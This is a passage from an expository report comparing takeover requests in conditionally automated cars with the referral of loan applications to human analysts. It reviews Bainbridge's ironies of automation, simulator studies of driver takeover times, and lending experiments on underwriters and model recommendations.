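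| The person is ready and informed | q, e | Good: an analyst at work, with a file | Poor: a driver who must rebuild situation awareness |
| People can reverse a mistake | L | Mixed: a refusal is easier to reverse than a bad loan | Poor: a crash is final |
| People can handle the cases that are hard for the machine | e | Mixed | Mixed |
| Enough people are available | W, q | Mixed: a queue can build up | Good: one driver per car |

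The scores don't add up to a total, because one bad condition can outweigh all the others. If 20% of drivers miss the time budget and the car can't stop by itself, it makes little difference how well the other 80% drive.

The time condition depends on the ratio of the time available to the time the person needs. A budget of ten seconds is more than three times the faster group's median but less than twice the slower group's. An underwriter with two days and a week's backlog is worse off than either group.

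Being able to reverse a decision also matters when nobody reviews the case beforehand. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, places automated lending decisions and fraud detectors at a level where the software normally works almost alone but people can override it afterwards. If people could not override a fraud detector, the catalogue would class it as out of human control, like high-frequency trading.

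A case that is hard for a machine may be just as hard for a person, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Faded lane markings are a good reason to hand control to the driver, who can follow the kerb, but thick fog blinds the driver as well as the camera. In lending, an analyst can allow for an applicant's parental leave, but may know no more than the model about someone with no borrowing history.

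Staffing is the one condition on which the Level 3 car does better than the lender, because a driver is always on board. A lender's reviewers have schedules and days off, and methods for learning to defer to several experts rarely account for this, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Lykouris and Weng show why a fixed referral band is inefficient when staffing and demand vary. On some days it sends reviewers more cases than they can handle, and on others it leaves them idle while the machine makes mistakes they could have prevented.

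### Loans without time and drivers with minutes

Some financial decisions are as rushed as those in driving. When a bank checks a card payment for fraud while the customer stands at the till, no analyst can look at it first. The software must either block the payment, which may leave an honest customer unable to pay, or allow it, which may lose the money. A person can review the case later, so the best automatic choice depends on which mistake people can still correct. It is usually easier to undo a blocked payment than to recover money that has reached a thief.

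Urgent credit falls between ordinary lending and driving. Someone may need a loan today to repair the car they drive to work. If each hour of waiting costs 50 once the applicant's own losses are included, referral in the earlier example stops being worthwhile after 4.6 hours instead of 23. The lender could still refer the case, but only to a reviewer who is free that morning. Putting the application in the same queue as one for a new kitchen would make the handoff harmful.

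In driving, a planned motorway exit can leave plenty of time. If the car asks the driver to take over 5 km ahead at 100 km/h, the driver has three minutes. Under the lognormal model, practically nobody in either group would fail to take over in that time. The model underestimates the risk here, because a driver who is fast asleep may not respond at all. But a driver who is awake can watch the traffic for a minute before taking the wheel, which should reduce e as well as q.

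Industrial operators may similarly arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift change to get a feel for what the process is doing, according to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Someone who must take over quickly has to act on minimal information.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft. She argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers may see operators as unreliable and want to remove them, but operators still have to do the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

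One of these tasks is taking over when something goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine operation, yet an operator who has only been watching gets less practice. Physical skills fade, so the operator may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Knowledge of the plant also fades unless the operator uses it and sees the results. Operators also can't keep watch for rare faults, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

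Her remedies depend on time and on a safe state:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically.
- If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down.
- If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

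When a failure is slightly slower, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. A request to take over driving within ten seconds seems to be this kind of case, but ordinary motorists don't have that training. They do keep some practice by driving manually on other roads, which an operator in a fully automated plant can't do.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to a referred loan. The analyst isn't taking over a process in motion, and she can read the file without the time pressure that Bainbridge says makes people less effective. The half-hour limit would apply to an employee who watches a stream of automatic approvals for errors, but not to someone who receives a case to decide.

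The argument about skill is stronger for lending. An analyst who sees only applications inside the referral band becomes less familiar with ordinary ones. She also gets little feedback on her decisions. Bainbridge reported concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. A bank that hires analysts after automating its easy cases faces the same problem.

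*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse. It extends the idea to the field's own reliance on training, which is the obvious remedy here, and on procedures, design and automation.

### Complacent controllers

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) apply this research to software that supports decisions. They focus on what they call the control problem, the tendency of people in charge of a reliable system to stop checking it. The tendency affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to remove it. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough that people trust it but still makes serious mistakes. People stay alert when a system often fails, and a system that is almost perfect needs little checking.

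They conclude that nobody can cure complacency directly, so designers have to work around it. In high-stakes settings, they see three options. One is to wait until the system is clearly better than a human expert. Another is to split the task, automating only what a machine does extremely well and leaving a person real work to do. The third is to use a system that is plainly imperfect, so that people don't defer to it.

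Their example of a well-divided task resembles a loan referral. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidental injuries, receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018, it planned to let software approve simple claims, using a model based on 12 million earlier ones. The software could not decline a claim, and any claim it didn't approve would go to an employee.

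A lender could copy this design by sending every proposed refusal to an analyst, but that would be expensive. In the loan example, reviewing an applicant with a 40% probability of default costs the lender 85 more than refusing her automatically. In return, an analyst would review applicants whose risk the model overestimates.

The control problem fits a Level 2 car best, because its driver's main job is to supervise. A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching, so the danger is that they will be unprepared when the request to take over comes. A loan analyst has to make a decision, which should protect her from the boredom of monitoring, but she can still defer to the machine's score if she sees it first. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that in many cases people who share a task with a machine should perhaps not see its output. A bank could easily hide the score until the analyst has formed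 her own view.

Their advice to wait for a system better than people is harder for a lender to follow, because the lender can't compare the model with its analysts on refused applicants. Using a plainly imperfect model isn't attractive either, because it would make more mistakes in the cases it decides alone.

Catch trials, in which a supervisor plants errors to see whether people notice them, are easier to run in lending than in driving. A bank can add a file with a known outcome to the queue, but a carmaker can't safely stage an emergency on a motorway. Zerilli and colleagues consider the method promising but say it needs more research.

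### Borrowing driving's terms for finance

Several authors have applied the language of automated driving to finance. Hughes (2019), in *Driverless Cars, and the Prospect of Level 5 Automation in Banking*, argues that consumer credit reached Level 3 decades ago. A card issuer may automatically approve an applicant with a score of 820 and reject one with 590, but leave one with 680 for a person to decide. If machine learning could make that person unnecessary, he says, the lender would reach Level 4. Recessions make him doubt that anyone will fully trust Level 5 in finance. He compares them to snowy roads. Each recession is different, so a model that has learned from only one is like a car trained on a single snowstorm.

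The comparison shows why a lender's model needs an operating domain that includes the state of the economy, but the levels of driving automation don't fit lending. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that the levels describe sustained control of a vehicle and whether a user must respond to a request to intervene. A loan decision happens only once. The test for Level 4 is whether the system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and a lender that can leave an application on hold already has the equivalent. The issuer that refers an applicant with a score of 680 to an analyst would therefore be at Level 4, even though it hasn't removed anyone from the process.

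A driver can see snow, but a lender may not notice a recession's effect on its customers until they miss payments on loans it has already made. By then, a whole portfolio may be outside the model's operating domain, and referring the next application to a person won't help with those loans.

In *An Engineering View of Regulating AI in Canada's Financial Institutions*, Rayside, Huang and Kapur (2020) took the US road safety regulator's guidance for automated vehicles and replaced its terms with financial ones. "Driver" became "operator", "occupant" became "consumer" and "test-track" became "historical data". Under the adapted guidance, banks should define an operating domain for each automated system, detect when the system has left it, and then move to a minimal risk condition, possibly by transferring control to a person. Banks should also plan to update or retire a system when its domain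 no longer matches the market.

These recommendations make sense for banks, but others depend on words with no clear financial meaning. Rayside and colleagues leave readers to define "safety", "hazard" and "crash". Without those definitions, a bank can't say what its minimal risk condition is. Suspending all lending would protect the bank from bad loans, but it would harm applicants who need credit.

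The translated text also says that the operator of a Level 3 financial system must always be ready to take back decisions, and suggests that banks consider monitoring the operator's engagement. That might suit someone overseeing automated trading, but a loan analyst can step away because a loan decision can wait. Rayside and colleagues note that handing control back to a driver is hard because a vehicle often needs timely control actions to continue safely.

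Other scales avoid this difficulty by measuring authority or economic function. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) classifies systems by their authority, which in lending ranges from retrieving credit data, to recommending terms, to issuing terms that a person has approved, to approving, denying and pricing loans without a person. The same model needs much stronger supporting evidence when it can refuse a loan than when it only summarises a file. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) ties its five levels of automated financial planning to economic functions, such as reducing the gap between what advisers and clients know. Neither authority nor economic function determines how long a person has to respond, so a lender would still have to check the six conditions separately.

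*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, which compares social care, aviation and road vehicles, warns that general principles must be applied carefully because each field has its own problems. In its social care case, software picked out older people at risk of falling, and call-centre staff then phoned them to choose a suitable service. The software therefore determined who got a call, although the project team often said it wasn't deciding anyone's care. A referral band in lending likewise determines which applicants an analyst sees.

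## Experiments on drivers who are asked to take over

The example of a driver with ten seconds used two invented groups, with median takeover times of 3 and 6 seconds. Researchers have measured takeover times in well over a hundred experiments, mostly in driving simulators, and the averages are usually closer to 3 seconds than to 6. But a driver who acts within three seconds may still steer badly, and the averages leave out drivers who never respond.

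### How researchers stage a takeover

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator with a full-size car body on a moving base and a 180-degree view of a three-lane motorway. After a practice drive, the simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h while the participants did a visually demanding task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The researchers told the participants that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it issued a takeover request.

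The request to take over came after about 14 minutes on average, signalled by a tone and an icon. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash ahead. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash (167 metres at 120 km/h), and half had 7 seconds (233 metres). They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to check that themselves. A separate group drove the same route manually and got no warning.

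Cameras and an eye tracker recorded when each driver looked up from the task, looked at the road and touched the wheel. Takeover time ended when the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, because smaller movements may be accidental or may only keep the car straight. Many later experiments use the same thresholds. To judge the quality of the response, Gold and colleagues also recorded mirror and shoulder checks. They measured the highest acceleration in any direction too, because a car that brakes or swerves close to the limit of its tyres' grip can become unstable.

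Other experiments vary the road, the task and the hazard. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies, almost all with a practice drive. The most common task was playing a game, which can occupy the eyes, hands and mind at once. Most experiments with a task made it compulsory so that all drivers were equally busy, and some offered points or other incentives. Five let drivers put the task aside when they wanted, as a cautious person might in a real car.

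All 36 studies report takeover time, but only eight report how many drivers crashed. Soares and colleagues also found that simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task tended to produce shorter takeover times and fewer crashes, so these experiments can make a handoff look safer than it is.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of this work. It covers 129 studies and 4,556 participants, and uses 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers.

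To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues looked at studies that had compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s* |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
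| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s* |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s* |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take much longer to take over when they are holding a device than when they are doing a hands-free visual task. One reason may be that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the console, but with only 28 usable participants they could easily have missed one. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover may be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. The car can stop a film on its own display, but a driver holding a phone still has to put it down.

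Drivers took over about a second faster the second time they were asked, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in more than one condition. The overall average of 2.72 seconds is therefore probably too low for a driver getting their first request on a real motorway.

Adding sound or vibration to a visual signal matters because a driver who is reading may not notice a light. Further refinements seem to help less. For example, signals that showed where the hazard was did not shorten takeover time, although they might still help the driver choose the right manoeuvre.

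Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and take over sooner than they need to.

Zhang and colleagues' statistical model multiplies the effects of these factors. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is doing a hands-free visual task and gets an audible request in an urgent situation with no other traffic. A handheld device raises the time by 26% and nearby traffic raises it by another 20%, which gives about 3.3 seconds. If the situation is also not urgent, with a time budget of at least 15 seconds, the prediction rises to 5.2 seconds.

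### Why more time makes drivers slower

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers given more time to take over responded later but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Those with a 5-second budget first acted after 2.1 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds after 2.9 seconds. The 7-second group therefore used 0.8 of its two extra seconds before acting and kept 1.2 for the manoeuvre. To stop from 120 km/h in time to avoid the crash, the average driver in the 5-second group would have had to brake at about 5.7 m/s², compared with 4.1 m/s² in the 7-second group.

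The drivers with less time also behaved worse. They braked more often, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The highest acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² in the 5-second group and 5.7 m/s² in the 7-second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corresponding averages for manual drivers were far lower, at 2.9 and 1.8 m/s², although there were only 13 manual drivers. Only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some drivers could have hit a car if one had been in their blind spot.

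Zhang and colleagues explain the later responses by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, which is weak evidence of how fast they could have done so in an emergency.

Short time budgets may also lower the average takeover time by removing some of the slowest drivers from the data. A driver who needs six seconds to take over will crash in a test that allows five, and the average leaves out drivers who crash without touching the controls.

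Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeover requests without time pressure, such as a car might issue before a planned motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until a request came. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Reading made them slower and their times more variable. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the median takeover time without time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than with it, depending on the task. A driver who takes 25 seconds may be checking the traffic carefully or finishing an article, and takeover time alone doesn't distinguish the two.

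*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. Giving drivers more time had different effects on how quickly they took over in different experiments, as these four examples show.

| Experiment | Time budgets | Average takeover times |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
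| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

When drivers get more warning time, their takeover time rises by much less than the added warning, if at all, so they have most of the extra time left for the manoeuvre.

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, researchers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. The recommendations vary partly because the hazards and drivers differ, and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as success. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15 because it felt better, while researchers who wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe accepted 10. One group also found that 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

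A time budget can be too long because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it. In the journal version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, then get worse when it is unnecessarily long. They propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer.

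That could work for a motorway exit, where the car can choose when to issue the request. It would help less with a sudden obstacle, because the range of the sensors limits how much time the car can give even a slow driver. The car would also have to predict how long each driver will take, and takeover times vary widely even within a single experiment.

### Ten seconds to respond and half a minute to settle

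Several of the studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend giving drivers 8 or 10 seconds to take over, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that calls 10 seconds adequate. The United Nations regulation makes a car wait about that long before it starts a stopping manoeuvre. However, drivers in another well-known experiment needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) had drivers take control repeatedly on a simulated motorway with gentle curves and a speed limit of 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for a minute before the automation came back on.

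Merat and colleagues analysed the first of these handoffs in each drive. They calculated how much the car wandered from side to side in its lane during each five-second interval. The wandering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in both drives. After the first ten seconds or so, drivers were steadier when the automation had switched off on a fixed schedule, probably because they could expect it.

The two figures measure different things. Researchers usually consider a time budget long enough if drivers avoid the hazard without too much trouble. Merat and colleagues started timing when the driver already had control and stopped when the car's position in its lane was steady. A driver could get a request with a 10-second budget, take over after 3 seconds and avoid the obstacle, but still wander within the lane for another half minute. At 100 km/h, the car covers almost a kilometre in 35 seconds.

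In the earlier roadworks example, ten seconds may be enough for drivers to get their hands on the wheel, but they would reach the narrow, unmarked lanes while their steering was still unsteady. A request 45 seconds ahead would give them enough time to steady their steering if they took over promptly. However, drivers who have more time tend to start taking over later.

The settling time also depends on what researchers measure. In a later simulator study, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, variation in steering wheel angle levelled off after about 8 seconds. Skin conductance, which rises with stress and arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds, in the last interval the study covered. A driver's steering movements may therefore become steady well before the driver is calm or the car holds a steady line.

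### Drivers who look but don't act

Merat and colleagues also tested whether a car could keep its driver attentive by tracking their eyes. In one drive, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, and by the third time this happened about half of them had learned to keep it on by facing the road. Eye tracking can therefore change where drivers look, but it can't show whether they are thinking about the traffic.

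In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a test track supervised a car that had driven itself reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Those who crashed seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

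These drivers were supervising the car, as at Level 2, and got no takeover request. A Level 3 driver who gets one is in a better position, because the request tells them that the car needs help. But a Level 3 car confirms that its driver has taken over by checking for eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the experiment shows that a driver can have both without understanding that they need to act. A stronger test would also check what the driver does next, such as whether they start to brake as the car approaches an obstacle.

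George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to study failures in which the system does not ask the driver to take over (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*). Twenty-four drivers wearing virtual reality headsets repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated drives, the system steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

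In half of these drives, the driver and the automation steered together, and each could sense the other's force on the wheel. In the other half, the automation gave way as soon as the driver applied more than a small force. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also felt less in control when the system resisted them. In a failure like this, the driver must both notice the danger and overcome a system that is still steering the wrong way. George and colleagues, who had told participants to expect failures, describe their evidence as preliminary.

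### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 45 most realistic studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car, and the rest used simulators with moving platforms. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the two settings directly. In that study, 26 people drove in a simulator and 12 others used Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. A researcher in the back seat of the Tesla triggered the requests, and a safety driver sat beside the participant.

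| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The simulator may exaggerate takeover times, but the two groups did not have the same task. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a screen to take control, while those in the Tesla could press the brake, turn the wheel or push a lever. The Tesla drivers had also had extra training for insurance purposes, and the researchers had told them to keep track of what Autopilot was doing. Requests to take over or hand back control came every 30 to 45 seconds, so nobody had time to become absorbed in anything else.

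Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between times in the simulator and times on the road. They sorted the times from each setting from fastest to slowest before calculating the correlations. Any two lists sorted this way will rise together, so a strong correlation shows that the two sets of times have a similar spread, not that someone who is slow in a simulator will also be slow on a motorway.

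Professional test drivers are faster still. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's average of 0.84 seconds over 272 failures on public roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four vehicle manufacturers. But a test driver's job is to watch the car and be ready for it to fail, whereas a Level 3 car appeals to its owner because it lets them stop watching the road.

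### The slow drivers behind the averages

Participants in these experiments know that something will happen. Most have practised using the system, and the request often comes within minutes. Gold and colleagues left out four drivers for noticing the crash scene early. Experiments that last an hour or two can't show how an owner would respond to an urgent request after months of using the car without one.

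Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers in a simulator may respond less urgently than they would on a road because they are in no danger. Being safe could also make them more willing to try a risky swerve. Expecting a request probably shortens takeover times, while feeling safe may lengthen them, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to the road than its size. For example, holding a phone will probably slow drivers on the road too, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

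An average can also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Suppose 98 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and two take 12.5 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as in the meta-analysis, but with a 10-second budget, two of the 100 drivers are too late. If those two never respond and the researchers leave them out, the average improves to 2.5 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. The average therefore gives some indication of how slow the slower drivers are. But it doesn't measure how often drivers will be asleep, and Zhang and colleagues say their results can't be used to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

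Rare failures are hard to detect in small experiments. If 30 drivers all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails to respond in time, a carmaker would need to test about 3,000 drivers without a single failure. That is about two-thirds of all the participants in the 129 studies. Those participants faced different hazards with different time budgets, so their results can't simply be combined.

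## Experiments and records on people who decide loan cases

Researchers can study loan decisions on a much larger scale than takeovers by drivers, because lenders keep records of the loans they make. In one experiment, people and software made about 140,000 real car loans. But lenders' records rarely show whether the person who receives a referred application decides it better than the model would have.

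A lender can't tell from overall accuracy whether referring a model's uncertain cases to an analyst will reduce errors. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 applications wrong, and an analyst would get 120 wrong. The model is unsure about 100 of the applications and gets 40 of those wrong. If the analyst would get only 30 of the 100 wrong, referring them to her cuts the total from 80 errors to 70, even though she is less accurate overall. If she would get 45 wrong, referring them raises the total to 85.

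### Two million applications for car loans

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed an experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. In 2013, the lender introduced software that could replace its underwriters and ran it alongside them. Each application had an equal chance of going to the software or to a person. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states led to 140,000 loans.

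The underwriters followed a guideline that sorted applicants into risk tiers by facts such as credit score and income, and set one interest rate for each tier. The software used such facts in an equation that estimated the risk of default. Either way, the lender's offer competed with other lenders' bids for the same customer.

The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a relative gain of 10.2%), and their default rate was 1.6 points lower (a relative drop of 6.8%). The software also charged interest rates 0.44 points higher, on an average of about 19%, so some of the extra profit probably came from higher rates rather than better judgement of risk.

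About two-fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated the remaining payments with a separate model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. The data cover the full original term of about 18,900 loans. Among those, the software's profit was 2.5 points higher and its default rate 1.7 points lower, so the main result doesn't depend on the estimates.

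Results on hard cases matter more for handoffs than the average does. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if a model trained on older loans would tend to make large errors in predicting its outcome. Underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. A lender might use a similar measure of complexity to decide which applications to refer to a person.

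The table shows how many percentage points more profit the software earned than the underwriters. Debt is relative to income.

| Borrower's credit score | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

The software's lead was largest for borrowers with low scores and heavy debts. It didn't shrink steadily as borrowers looked safer, and it was still large for the safest-looking borrowers in the table.

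The software's lead over the underwriters was largest on the cases that were hardest to predict, which seems to weaken the case for referring them to people. The underwriters' pay may explain part of that lead. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, points out that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Those terms gave them a reason to win a deal even when the loan was poor.

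The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans to high-risk borrowers above 125% of the car's value, so an offer just below 125% was more likely to win the customer. Human underwriters made a disproportionate number of loans just below the limit, at lower rates and to riskier borrowers. Jansen and colleagues found that the software's lead in profit was 7.5 points on loans just below the limit and 2.3 points on other loans nearby. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If so, the wider gap on complex loans may reflect the underwriters' pay more than their ability.

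Indarte also notes that the study has no data on rejected applicants, which would have helped to confirm that the two groups of applications were alike. The number of good customers each side refused is also unknown. The underwriters received a random half of all applications rather than referrals, so their cases included easy ones that no lender would pay a person to review.

### Suppliers who could adjust a recommendation

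*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) found that lending improved when people could add their own judgement to a model's recommendation. The lenders in the experiment were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to predict late payment and recommends a credit line for each customer.

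An earlier draft, *Machine + Man* (2019), describes the experiment in detail. It involved 428 lenders with close to 500,000 customers in total. In December 2018, a random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider set to the recommended credit line. The service invited them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation.

The gap between what the model recommended and what lenders lent grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. Lenders in the slider group made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more than in the control group, and customers' average score from a separate credit bureau rose by two to three points more on a scale of 0 to 100. The draft counts any late payment as a default, which is much milder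 than a default on a car loan.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which there is little public information. The lenders with the slider did no better than the others on public companies or on private ones with social media accounts. One would expect this if people help mainly by using information the model doesn't have.

In the draft, however, payments got worse among customers who had many suppliers, perhaps because lenders took more risk to win their business. Orders grew by 68% more in the slider group. The published version's abstract also reports lower risk and higher orders overall, with stronger effects in competitive markets. A supplier may be right to accept a slow payer who buys a lot, but the predictions of a model trained only to predict late payment can't show whether the extra sales justify the risk.

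Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private information explains the improvement. Lenders changed their behaviour most for newer customers, although they should know more about old ones. The changes also appear larger for public companies than for private ones. Sutherland considers other explanations, including that the slider worked by drawing attention to the decision (salience). The draft's answer on newer customers is that lenders said they investigate a customer thoroughly at the start, when the model has few past transactions to learn from.

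The experiment also didn't compare people with a machine, because lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation. The amounts they lent differed from it by 62% on average, and the slider only made departures easier. The slider was tested for about two months, and the service didn't save the adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Costello was on the scoring company's advisory board.

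An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. The FDIC is wary of frequent overrides, but in this experiment, larger departures from the model were associated with fewer late payments. A low rate could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking it. To find out whether overrides help, a lender has to compare the outcomes of overridden cases with those of similar cases in which people followed the model.

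### Why people helped in one experiment and not in the other

The car lender's underwriters replaced the software on a random half of the applications, while the suppliers started with the model's recommendations and chose which ones to adjust. The suppliers could therefore leave a recommendation unchanged when they knew nothing special about the customer. Someone who is worse than the model on average can still improve its results this way, like the analyst who gets 30 of the 100 hard cases wrong.

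The suppliers may also have had more information to add than the car lender's underwriters. They traded with their customers and could learn, for example, that a struggling company intended to pay an invoice. The underwriters worked from an application that a dealer had sent in and a guideline that reduced it to a risk tier.

Incentives may have helped too. A supplier loses its own money if a customer doesn't pay, whereas part of a car underwriter's pay depended on the number of contracts. But a supplier's credit staff may also have had bonuses, which Costello and colleagues couldn't observe.

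*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a company that lends to small businesses in Zhejiang, China. According to slides on the study, loan officers decided alone until 2020, and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided after seeing the software's recommendation.

Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit to the software's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to reduce to a number. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's. A discussant of *The value of Man in AI and Man* lists examples of soft information from the officers' written comments, including business prospects, family support and explanations for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem. The study uses company records rather than random assignment, so officers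 may have looked for soft information in the cases where it was most likely to help.

### Reviewers who see the machine's advice

An analyst who sees a model's output may follow it too readily or ignore it when it is right. Green and Chen proposed three tests for people who make predictions with an algorithm's help, as *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes:

- Accuracy: people should predict better with the algorithm than without it.
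- Reliability: people should judge the algorithm's performance and their own correctly, and rely on it accordingly.
- Fairness: people should use the algorithm without bias on grounds such as race or gender.

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation from a good model will become more accurate, but will also accept all of the model's mistakes.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment that bears on the second and third tests. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from software that was either fair or discriminatory. According to a European Commission summary, they were equally likely to follow either kind of software.

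EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's account of the project, reports that participants largely ignored the software's advice. But EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that fair software reduced gender bias without eliminating it.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how all of these findings can be true. Suppose that reviewers left to themselves approve men 10 percentage points more often than women. The discriminatory software recommends men 20 points more often, and the fair software recommends both equally. If reviewers adopt either system's recommendation 30% of the time, the final gaps are:

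- Discriminatory software: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 points
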